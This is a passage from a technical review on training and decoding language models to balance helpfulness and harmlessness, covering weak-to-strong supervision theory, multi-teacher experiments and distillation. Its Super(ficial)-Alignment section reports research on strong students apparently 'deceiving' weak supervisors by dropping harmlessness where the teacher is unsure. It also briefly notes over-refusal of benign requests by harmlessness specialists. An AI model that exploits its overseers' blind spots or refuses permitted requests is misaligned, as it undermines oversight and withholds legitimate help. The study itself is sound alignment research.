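Tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B used reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. With Best-of-N, setting $\lambda$ below its calibrated value violated the cost limit, and setting it higher reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. In the Llama comparison, which used separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models for scoring, Best-of-N was the best decoding method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, with competitive harmlessness, but Safe RLHF had the best overall trade-off.

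The token-by-token methods were less helpful than the starting model. The main difficulty is scoring unfinished text, because a reward model trained on complete responses may badly misjudge an opening sentence. The strongest of these methods used a value function trained to predict the final reward. Huang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with little benefit from choosing among finished responses. But they generated their candidates with beam search, which tends to produce near-copies, so they had less to choose from.

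GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Best-of-N hardly changed with $\lambda$, even when $\lambda$ was zero. The LARA paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible because a judge that merges the two goals would miss a trade-off between them. The scoring models may also share preferences with the models that selected the responses, which would make the real improvement smaller than their scores suggest.

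### The cost of decoding

Decoding methods need less training but more compute for every answer. Shi and colleagues trained each PPO policy on three GPUs for 18 hours, or 54 GPU-hours. Two specialists took 108 GPU-hours, while multi-objective RLHF at eleven weightings would take 594. The table compares the requirements for two goals.

| Method | Policies to train | Held in memory when answering | Computation when answering |
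|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | One per weighting | One policy | One pass per token |
| Weight interpolation | Two | One policy | One pass per token |
| MOD | Two | Two policies, or one with two adapters | Two passes per token |
| Contrasting prompts | None | One policy | Four passes per token |
| Reward-guided decoding | None | One policy and its scorers | Many candidates to write and score |

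Low-rank adapters reduce MOD's memory use, because the specialists can share one copy of the original parameters. They do not remove the second pass.

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces trained specialists with contrasting prompts. For each goal, GPT-4 writes one prompt that encourages high-scoring responses and one that encourages low-scoring ones. The method then favours tokens that are more likely under the first prompt than under the second. It still needs a reward model for each goal to select the examples GPT-4 uses to write the prompts. Tested on one goal at a time, the method raised Phi-2's helpfulness on HH-RLHF from 1.43 to 1.76 and its harmlessness from −0.53 to −0.20. It improved a Llama-2-7B model already trained with PPO by less, raising the average of the two scores from 2.73 to 2.83.

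Reward-guided methods are the slowest. Son and colleagues measured 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens for ordinary generation, 1.0 for Best-of-N with 16 candidates, 3.14 for block-by-block decoding with fixed weights, and 3.28 for RMOD. Finding the worst-case weights therefore adds less than 5% to the time for block-by-block decoding, and nearly all the extra time over ordinary generation comes from generating and scoring candidates. Huang and colleagues also name slower decoding as the main drawback of their search.

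A tenfold slowdown may be acceptable for a developer exploring trade-offs on a few thousand prompts, but it is expensive to run in an assistant with millions of users. One solution is to generate a set of responses with the slow method once, then fine-tune a model on them. Son and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it on responses that RMOD had produced with the same model. The fine-tuned model won 57.9% of GPT-4o's worst-case comparisons, close to RMOD's 59.1%, and ran at ordinary speed.

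## Which errors a strong student inherits from mixed weak labels

Suppose two weak teachers score candidate responses, the developer merges the scores into one set of labels, and a stronger student learns to predict those labels. The student can also learn the teachers' mistakes, and whether it ends up better than they are depends on which ones it copies.

Most of the theory concerns students that predict numbers, such as a reward model that learns to reproduce a teacher's scores. "Error" here means the average squared difference from the true score.

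### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a weak reward model overrates long answers and also makes haphazard mistakes because its internal representation of text is crude. A stronger student trained on its scores can easily learn that long answers score higher, but it has no simple way to reproduce the haphazard mistakes from its own, better features, so it leaves them out. If the two kinds of mistake are uncorrelated, and the length bias contributes 1 to the teacher's squared error and the haphazard mistakes contribute 4, the teacher's total error is 5 and the student's is 1.

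Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They call the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels the *misfit*, and show that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

In the example, the misfit is 4. The theorem requires that the student can represent the true scores and that it finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. The set of functions it can learn must also be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Training only a network's final linear layer makes the set convex.

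The proof uses the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth. The student is the point in its set closest to the teacher, and the truth lies in the same set, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also trained a student on each of eight weak teachers and ranked the students by their teacher's error minus the misfit. The top-ranked student had the lowest true error, but that error was 1.07, while the formula gave 0.90. The two can differ because a real student cannot represent the truth exactly.

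A bigger student isn't always stronger. When data for learning representations were scarce, a two-layer network learned better representations than an eight-layer network, and an eight-layer student did worse than its two-layer teacher. A student flexible enough to reproduce every weak label would have no misfit with the labels and would copy every mistake. A large language model might come close to this if trained for long enough on the same weak labels.

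*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, where the misfit becomes a KL divergence. This setting is closer to how reward models learn from comparisons, but it still involves only one teacher.

### Mixing labels is mixing students

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask how much a student should trust each of several weak teachers. All the teachers estimate the same true score $f$, and teacher $j$ gives the labels $g_j = f + e_j$, where $e_j$ is its error. The student is a *linear learner*, which means that adding two sets of labels adds the resulting predictions. Least-squares training of a final layer has this property, and so does ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, as long as the developer keeps the settings fixed. If $T$ turns a set of labels into a trained student, then

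$$T\big(w g_1 + (1-w) g_2\big) = w\,T g_1 + (1-w)\,T g_2.$$

Training a student on a 70:30 mix of two teachers' labels gives the same predictions as training one student on each teacher and mixing their predictions 70:30. After training the two students, the developer can try any weighting without training again.

The simplest linear learner is a *projection student*, which finds the closest function to its labels that it can represent. Each teacher's error then splits into a part that the student can represent, $p_j$, and a part that it leaves out. With two teachers, the student's error is

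$$A + \mathbb{E}\big[(w p_1 + (1-w) p_2)^2\big] = A + w^2 a + (1-w)^2 b + 2w(1-w)c.$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, $a$ and $b$ are the average squares of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c$ is the average of their product. The parts that the student leaves out do not appear, so a teacher's value depends on the student as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two cases that have the same teacher errors, 8 and 2 (an average of 5), and a student with $A = 2$. If the student can represent only the smaller error, training on each teacher separately gives student errors of 2 and 4, an average of 3. If it can represent only the larger error, the student errors are 10 and 2, an average of 6.

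Weighting teachers by their accuracy can therefore go badly wrong. The table shows one of Li and Cai's constructions with made-up numbers and uncorrelated errors.

| Teacher | Total error | Part the student inherits | Weight that makes the labels most accurate | Weight that makes the student most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 91% |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.0 | 90% | 9% |

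The student inherits an error of 0.81 with the weights that make the labels most accurate, but only 0.09 with the other weights, because it can then rely on a teacher whose large mistakes it would not reproduce anyway.

Choosing the teacher on which the student improves most does not always give the best student. Suppose one teacher has an error of 9 and its student 4, while another has an error of 1.5 and its student 0.5. The first student improves by 5 and the second by only 1, but the second has the lower error. A large misfit, which Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for when choosing weak models, is therefore not enough to identify the best teacher.

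When a student shrinks its predictions, as ridge regression does, the formula has another term, and a teacher's mistake can help. Suppose a student predicts half of whatever score it is trained on, and the true score is 1. It predicts 0.5 if the teacher gives the correct score, but 1 if the teacher mistakenly gives a score of 2.

### The same labels, opposite weights

The developer cannot tell which errors the student inherits, because that would require knowing the true scores. Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabelled data may not help.

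In their example, each response has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first teacher's score is $2u + z + v$, and the second's is $-2u + z - v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so the two teachers would train students with scores $2u + z$ and $-2u + z$. Two different true scores are possible:

| | First case | Second case |
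|---|---|---|
| True score | $\tfrac12 u + v$ | $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
| First teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Second teacher's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Best weights for the student | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's error at the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error at equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

At weight $w$ on the first teacher, the student's score is $(4w-2)u + z$. Matching the true coefficient of $u$ requires $w = 5/8$ in the first case and $w = 3/8$ in the second. The teachers give the same labels in both cases, so the developer cannot use the labels or the trained students to tell which case holds. Whatever method the developer uses, its expected error will exceed the best attainable by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Equal weights limit the excess to 0.25.

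Knowing the teachers' accuracy does not always help either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, both teachers have an error of exactly 5. A student trained on the first teacher has an error of about 4.8 or 7.5, depending on a part of the true score that neither teacher can detect.

### What a few clean labels settle

A few *clean labels*, trusted measurements of the true score, can resolve the choice. In the example with three features, the developer multiplies each clean label by $u$ and averages the results to estimate whether the true coefficient is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. If the measurements have noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the developer chooses the weights from $n$ clean labels, the expected error exceeds the best attainable by $(1+\sigma^2)/n$. This excess is 0.01 with 100 noiseless labels, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

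With two teachers, the only missing fact is how the true score correlates with the difference between the two students. With $m$ teachers, at most $m-1$ such numbers are missing. Li and Cai show that the expected excess error is at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\, d}{n},$$

where $v_0^2$ bounds the average squared size of the clean labels, measured from any estimate the developer already has. The number $d$ is at most $m-1$ and measures how much about the weights remains unknown. It can be smaller if the developer knows exactly how each teacher's training turned true scores into predictions, but this is unlikely for language models. The number of clean labels needed therefore grows with the number of teachers, not with the number of parameters in the student.

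The developer could also train the student on the clean labels alone. Li and Cai compare this with using the weak teachers, for normally distributed data and a student that can represent the truth. Suppose the true score has an effective dimension of 500, roughly the number of separate quantities the student has to learn, and the label noise has variance 1. If the best mix of teachers leaves an error of 0.1, the weak teachers stop being useful at about 5,000 clean labels.

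A random sample of clean labels can also miss rare cases. If one prompt in a thousand involves a particular danger, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer who cares about harmlessness would therefore need to collect such prompts deliberately.

### Two teachers with different targets

Helpfulness and harmlessness teachers estimate different scores, so applying Li and Cai's results to them is an inference. Write the true scores as $f_{\text{help}}$ and $f_{\text{safe}}$ and the teachers' errors as $e_{\text{help}}$ and $e_{\text{safe}}$. If the developer wants a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the mixed labels are

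$$\underbrace{w f_{\text{help}} + (1-w) f_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{the intended target}} \;+\; \underbrace{w e_{\text{help}} + (1-w) e_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{the combined error}}.$$

The formula for the student's error still holds for error measured from this combined target, but $w$ now represents how much the developer values each goal. Giving an unreliable harmlessness teacher less weight would reduce the error the student inherits from it, but would also train the student toward a different balance between the goals. Clean labels for each goal can show where a teacher is wrong, but they don't determine how much helpfulness a gain in harmlessness is worth.

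A fixed weight may also be the wrong approach. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) studies models that learn several tasks using pseudo-labels (labels predicted by other models). It finds that, on each example, a model with a good trade-off prioritises the task more likely to produce such an example. By analogy, harmlessness should get more weight on prompts that resemble red-teaming, and unlabelled prompts could help the student recognise which prompts those are.

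Another inference is that a linear student trained on mixed scores learns exactly the weighted sum of the scores its two specialist versions would learn. Mixing the labels therefore gives it no scoring function beyond mixtures of those specialists.

The policy trained on the mixed score can still favor an answer that neither specialist favors, because an answer that ranks second on both goals can rank first on their sum. In the earlier three-answer example, the policy trained with equal weights gives the partial answer 58% of the time, compared with about 2% for either specialist.

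Neither conclusion holds exactly for a fine-tuned language model, because its internal features change during training. Training on mixed scores and mixing two trained students can therefore give different results, and the fine-tuned model might find a better or worse compromise than the linear theory allows. The equivalence also fails when teachers compare pairs instead of giving scores, because pooling their verdicts loses the margins. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and did not establish how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

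### Independent errors and shared blind spots

Averaging reduces the teachers' errors if they are independent, but if both teachers make the same mistake, every weighted average keeps it in full. In the example with three features, both teachers add $z$ to their scores although neither possible true score contains it. This adds 1 to the student's error at every weighting, half of the best attainable error of 2.

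The table shows how this affects a policy in the three-answer example, with equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, if the student inherits the teachers' errors in full.

| Errors in scoring the partial answer | How often the policy gives it |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The helpfulness teacher underrates it by 0.3 | 23% |
| Both teachers underrate it by 0.3 | 6% |
| One underrates it by 0.3 and the other overrates it by 0.3 | 58% |

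However, two weak specialists can each be reliable on their own goal and still judge compromises poorly when combined, because they score different goals. In the true scores, the full answer leads the partial one by 0.4 on helpfulness and trails it by 0.6 on harmlessness, so the partial answer leads by only 0.1 when each score has a weight of one half. Suppose each teacher's estimate of its gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The helpfulness teacher then ranks the two answers correctly 98% of the time and the harmlessness teacher more than 99% of the time, but their weighted sum does so only 76% of the time. If the two teachers always make the same error, this falls to 69%.

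Language models often do make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges that choose the better of two responses. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

One study built ten judges by giving two prompts to each of five open-weight models. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 on RewardBench, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they were equivalent to 2.9. These results show that shared errors are common, but they do not directly measure the overlap between a helpfulness specialist's errors and a harmlessness specialist's, because all ten judges answered the same question.

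Hossain and colleagues found that more accurate judges were not more independent. The frontier judges GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was just 0.07. This is mildly encouraging for weak supervision, since a strong student may not already share its weak teachers' mistakes. However, the study did not train any students on the judges' verdicts.

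Choosing teachers from different model families may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern among their open-weight judges on the UltraFeedback dataset, but a slight opposite effect on RewardBench. Specialists fine-tuned from the same small model would probably share at least that model's blind spots.

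Even a low correlation between two teachers' errors doesn't guarantee that combining their labels helps the student, because only the errors that the student inherits matter. Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' errors are $u + v$ and $u - v$, where $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and equally large, and the student can represent only $u$. The teachers' errors are uncorrelated, and averaging their labels halves the squared error. But the student inherits the same error, $u$, from both teachers, so it gains nothing from the second.

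Comparing the teachers cannot reveal a mistake they share, because subtracting one score from the other cancels it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that a group of judges cannot by itself rank errors that all of them endorse. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. That set has to include responses the teachers agree on, because a developer who checks only disagreements will miss these mistakes.

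## Experiments with several specialised teachers

A direct test of mixed weak supervision would train a strong student with two weaker specialists, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, but they used a weak teacher only for harmlessness and took their helpfulness labels from people.

### Where a student loses harmlessness

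Yang and colleagues wanted to know which harmlessness judgements a student loses when it also learns helpfulness. They drew three sets of 4,000 comparisons from CAI-Harmless, a dataset of single-turn conversations. They trained the weak teacher on the correct labels for one set, had it label another for the student, and used the third for testing. The student also learned from 4,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF.

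The reward-modelling experiments used GPT-2 models of four sizes and OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters as teachers and students, with each student larger than its teacher. Later policy-training experiments added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Let $M(x)$ be the probability that a reward model gives to the correct choice in a comparison. With $M_s$ for the student, $M_w$ for the weak teacher and CE for cross-entropy, the student minimises

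$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M_s(x), M_w(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{helpful}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M_s(x), 1)\big].$$

The two loss terms have equal weight, but their gradients can differ in size. The size of the gradient on a score gap equals the distance between the student's probability and its target. If the student is at 50%, a helpfulness label with a target of 100% gives a gradient of 0.5, while a harmlessness teacher that is 60% sure gives a gradient of only 0.1. Helpfulness training can therefore easily override harmlessness when the weak teacher is unsure.

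Yang and colleagues define the *conflict tax* as the harmlessness comparisons that a student gets right when it learns harmlessness alone, but wrong when it learns both goals. Their *deception score* is the share of these comparisons that the weak teacher did not judge confidently but the strong model could have. A comparison counts towards this share if a copy of the strong model, trained on correct labels, gives the right choice a probability of at least 75% and the weak teacher gives it less than 75%. If a student loses 200 comparisons and 80 of them meet this condition, the score is 0.4.

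In reward modelling, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The score rose as the student became more capable for a given teacher, and fell as the teacher improved for a given student. The pattern also held at other confidence thresholds, and for policies trained with DPO or with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model.

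Yang and colleagues suspect that strong models detect what their teachers don't know and sacrifice those cases first. A simpler explanation, which their own example illustrates, is that the student had barely learned those cases in the first place. In the example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The weak teacher, a GPT-2 model, gave the safe answer a probability of 43%. The student, Mistral-7B, gave it 99% after training on correct labels, but only 53% after training on the weak labels alone, and adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 30%. The same shift in log-odds would have lowered a probability of 90% to 77%, and the student would still have chosen correctly.

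A more capable student also has more cases of this kind to lose. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the teacher and found that the deception score grew faster than the region. But the size of the region doesn't show how narrowly the student had learned the cases in it. They also ran each experiment only once, and the conflict tax counts losses without subtracting gains. A second run on harmlessness alone would probably have flipped some borderline cases too, so part of the tax may be noise.

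Their attempts to reduce the problem also fit the simpler explanation. They trained the student only on cases that the teacher had labelled correctly and with high confidence, so that the student never saw the teacher's mistakes. This should have helped if students were learning the teacher's blind spots from those mistakes, but it did not. Filtering also removes the harmlessness labels from the uncertain cases, which leaves helpfulness training unopposed there.

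Adding an intermediate model worked better. The weak teacher first trained a medium-sized model, which then labelled data for Mistral-7B. This improved Mistral's accuracy and consistently lowered its deception score, presumably because the intermediate model gave more confident labels on cases that were difficult for the original teacher.

Where the losses fall matters even without deception, because a developer who audits the student with the same weak teacher will miss many of them. A set of trusted examples should therefore include cases on which that teacher is unsure. The experiment is less informative about trade-offs, because Yang and colleagues tested only harmlessness and did not measure how much helpfulness the student gained in return.

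### Several weak teachers, one goal at a time

Other researchers have used several weak teachers together, but not to teach conflicting goals. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024), each teacher covered part of an image-recognition task. The teachers used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the student used the much stronger DINOv2. At the most specialised level, eight teachers each covered 125 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset.

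The method has to decide which teacher should label each image without knowing the right answer:

1. Train the student on labels from one generalist teacher.
2. Let the student guess the class of each image, and choose the specialist whose answer is closest to that guess.
3. Discard labels that disagree too strongly with the student's predictions.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with more specialised teachers.

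If an oracle always picked the right specialist, each doubling of the number of teachers would raise label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Choosing specialists by the student's guesses achieved about two-thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and filtering, the student recovered over 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than a student taught by the generalist alone.

This is a version of comparison (b), between specialised teachers and a joint one, and the specialised teachers do better. But each image has one correct class and so one right specialist, while the lock request concerns both goals at once. Choosing the teacher closest to the student's own answer could also reinforce the student's bias, since a student inclined to give full instructions would keep choosing the helpfulness teacher. Liu and Alahi say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to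 language or reward modelling.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding et al., 2024) combines weak language models at each token. Its method adapts AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains a series of classifiers, each focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *EnsemW2S* treats each token as an example. After training one weak model, the method gives more weight to the tokens that model predicted wrongly and trains another model on a sample drawn with those weights.

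Each model's vote depends on its weighted error rate $\epsilon$ and the error rate $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ of the model before fine-tuning:

$$\alpha = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} - \log\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}.$$

If the original model gets 60% of tokens wrong, a fine-tuned model that gets 50% wrong has a vote of 0.41, and one that gets 40% wrong has a vote of 0.81. The method then averages the models' next-token probabilities, weighted by their votes, to generate answers that train the strong student.

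Agrawal and colleagues used up to five weak models, each with 3 billion parameters, to teach a student with 7 billion. The table gives percentage accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with training and test questions of similar difficulty.

| Questions | Student of one weak model | Student of the ensemble | Strong model trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
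| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

The ensemble closed 71% to 82% of the gap that remained after training with one weak model. When the weak models had labels only for easy questions and the student was given hard ones, the gains on the same datasets ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 points.

All the weak models had the same goal, and the method depends on this. It needs a correct token to identify where a model went wrong, but a refusal to the lock request is correct for harmlessness and wrong for helpfulness. The averaging would also be unsuitable for two such specialists. Sampling from an average of next-token probabilities is the same as choosing a model at random for every token, rather than once per prompt, so one specialist could start a refusal and the other could finish it.

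*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the subject because it uses data on helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses three much smaller teachers, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, to train Llama-2-70B. The teachers first learned from correct labels on half of the data. For the other half, they and the student had only the questions.

In each round of training, all three teachers answer every question, and the method keeps the answer to which the student assigns the highest average probability per token. A separate copy of the student, fine-tuned on bad behaviour, writes an answer for the student to avoid. The student then learns to prefer the teacher's answer, using DPO with an extra term that directly raises that answer's probability. Each teacher learns in the same way from the student's answers, so the teachers improve too.

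An outside reward model scored the results. "Best other method" is the highest score among six alternatives, which differ from column to column.

| Method | HH-RLHF helpful | HH-RLHF harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on weak answers | 38.3 | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Best other method | 52.8 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| MACPO, one round | 58.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| MACPO, three rounds | 69.8 | 70.3 | 63.5 |

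Human raters also preferred MACPO. Against the best method designed for teachers stronger than their students, it won 74% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 12%. On harmlessness, it won 50% and lost 23%. With one teacher, the student began to get worse after the second round, while with three it improved throughout. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of answers.

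Part of the advantage over plain fine-tuning may come from extra information, because the models that write bad answers are first trained on labelled examples of bad behaviour, which plain fine-tuning on the teachers' answers doesn't use. Performance dropped substantially when Lyu and colleagues replaced the student's own bad answers with ones from the weak teachers. It also dropped when they stopped the teachers from improving, so the original weak teachers alone do not account for the final scores.

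However, the three teachers differ in their base model and all teach the same goal in any one run, so they are not specialised by objective. Lyu and colleagues ran the helpful and harmless data separately, so the scores of 69.8 on helpfulness and 70.3 on harmlessness come from different students. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they kept only comparisons in which the preferred answer was also safe, so one label covered both goals.

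Their rule for choosing among answers might also work badly with a helpful and a harmless teacher. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, which are easy for a language model to predict, so the rule might favour the harmless teacher's refusals even on ordinary questions, whatever balance the developer wanted.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities rather than a score or a label. If the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote, it never learns how to continue after its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* avoids this problem by using responses the student writes. The teacher computes probabilities for every next token in each response, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

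With several teachers, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_k w_{k,t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_{k,t}\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in its response, and $p_t$ and $q_{k,t}$ are the student's and teacher $k$'s probabilities for token $t$. The weights $w_{k,t}$ add up to 1.

This is closely related to multi-objective decoding. For a given opening of a response, and leaving out the subscript $t$, the weighted sum rearranges into

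$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q) - \log Z, \qquad \bar q = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k q_k^{w_k}.$$

The best student therefore predicts the next token with the weighted product of its teachers' probabilities, as multi-objective decoding does. Distillation builds that combination into one model, which needs only one forward pass per token. But it also fixes the weight given to each teacher, so a developer who wants a different balance has to distil again.

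Matching teachers' probabilities is also risky when the teachers are weak, because a student that matches a weaker policy perfectly also copies its mistakes. The theory of weak supervision relies on the student not reproducing some of the teacher's errors, but this method penalises the student each time it avoids one. For decoding, Shi and colleagues suggest applying only the change that fine-tuning made to a small model. That change might also work better as a distillation target.

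Developers use on-policy distillation to combine specialist teachers as large as the student. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) list MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as recent models trained with several teachers in this way. Developers usually give each prompt a label, such as "mathematics" or "code", and take all supervision for that prompt from the matching teacher.

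### Weighting teachers by how much they changed

A single label for the whole prompt is too coarse when a response draws on several skills. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reweight the teachers at every token. The teachers all started from the same reference model, so they measure how far each teacher's next-token predictions have moved from that model's. On average, a teacher has moved furthest on prompts from its own field, and they take a large movement as a sign that its predictions are reliable.

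The raw distances are not comparable between teachers. On mathematics prompts, the code teacher had moved by 6.33 on average and the mathematics teacher by only 4.08. The method therefore divides each distance by that teacher's average over a mixed set of prompts. If these averages were 8 for the code teacher and 3 for the mathematics teacher, the adjusted distances would be 0.79 and 1.36. Squaring these and then converting them to weights would give the mathematics teacher 75% of the total weight.

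Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with three teachers of the same size, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. Before this training, the student averaged 24.9 over the three skills. Using the matching teacher for each test would give an average of 30.5. The results for prompts with a single skill are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
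|---|---|---|
| Averaging the teachers' parameters | 26.7 | 31% |
| Distillation with equal weights | 28.0 | 54% |
| Distillation with weights by distance | 30.0 | 91% |
| Distillation with the correct prompt labels | 30.2 | 94% |

When most training prompts combined two skills, the weighted method closed 98% of the gap. No single specialist, or random choice among them, balanced the skills nearly as well. For example, the instruction-following teacher scored 47.7 on its own skill but only 15.8 on mathematics, while the student scored about 47.6 and 22.9.

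This success is weak evidence about conflicting goals, because learning one skill hardly damaged the others. None of the specialists scored more than 1.3 points below the starting student on another specialist's skill. By contrast, training a specialist in helpfulness or harmlessness often makes it much worse at the other.

Weighting teachers by their distance from the reference model might still work well for those goals on dangerous prompts, because harmlessness training presumably changes a model most there. The method has trouble with harmless requests that sound alarming. A harmlessness specialist that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program has probably also moved far from the reference model on that prompt. The method would then give the specialist a large weight even though it is wrong, because distance measures how much training changed a teacher, not whether the change was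 an improvement.

### Putting the goals in order

Jang and colleagues, working with the AI developer Cohere, add a strict order of priorities to on-policy distillation. The student writes several responses to each prompt, and reward functions score them on every goal. Each response is then supervised by the specialist teacher for the most important goal it fails. A response fails a yes-or-no goal, such as correctness, if it scores below the maximum, and a graded goal, such as brevity, if it scores below the average for its prompt. If a response passes every test, the student learns nothing from it.

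A lower-priority specialist could still undo what the student learned from a higher-priority one. The method therefore removes the conflicting part of its advice. Let $d$ be the supervising teacher's correction, meaning the changes it recommends to the student's log-probabilities, shifted so that they average zero under the student's probabilities. Let $c$ be the correction from a teacher with higher priority. If the two point in opposing directions, so that their inner product is negative, the method replaces $d$ with

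$$d' = d - \frac{\langle d, c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c,$$

which is neutral toward $c$.

This could help a student find compromises, as the three-answer example shows. Suppose a safe partial answer scores 0.6 on both goals, $\beta$ is 0.1, and one token decides which answer the student gives. The student starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, and harmlessness has priority. When the helpfulness specialist supervises a refusal, its full correction would make the student give the full answer 98% of the time. After the method removes the part that opposes the harmlessness specialist, the target is 12% full answers, 78% partial answers and 10% refusals. The two specialists' corrections almost cancel out on the full answer and the refusal, leaving the mild push towards the partial answer that they share.

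If the partial answer scores only 0.4 on both goals, the target becomes 53% full answers, 6% partial answers and 41% refusals. Average harmlessness falls from 0.47 to 0.43, even though harmlessness has priority. The correction is neutral only for very small steps, so Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic with no guarantee for the final rewards.

The experiments tested mathematics, not helpfulness and harmlessness. The student and its teachers all started from the same model, which has about 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. The measure is the share of a specialist's improvement that the student keeps. Zero means the student is no better than the starting model, 100% means it matches the best specialist for that goal, and a negative value means it got worse.

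The table gives results with four specialists and lists the most important goal on the left. The coin flip is a calculated mixture that matches the new method's accuracy by using the reasoning specialist for 90.5% of prompts and the conciseness specialist for the rest.

| Policy | Correct answers | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic distillation | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
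| Reinforcement learning, correctness first | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Rewarded soup, extra weight on correctness | 30.5% | 63.5% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |
| Coin flip | 90.6% | 92.9% | 2.5% | −6.0% | 16.6% |

The new method keeps about 90% of the gains on the two most important goals, while the best alternative keeps 57% on one and 64% on the other. The starting model solved 71.1% of the problems and the best specialist solved 75.2%, so keeping 90.6% of the gain instead of 57.1% adds only about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The standard errors on those two shares are 15 and 9.5 points, and the estimates come from single training runs.

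The reasoning specialist is better than the combined student by Jang and colleagues' own order of priorities, because it gives more correct answers and better reasoning. The student is somewhat more concise and efficient, but under a strict ordering those gains should never justify a loss of correctness. It beats the coin flip on conciseness and efficiency but has lower reasoning and verification scores.

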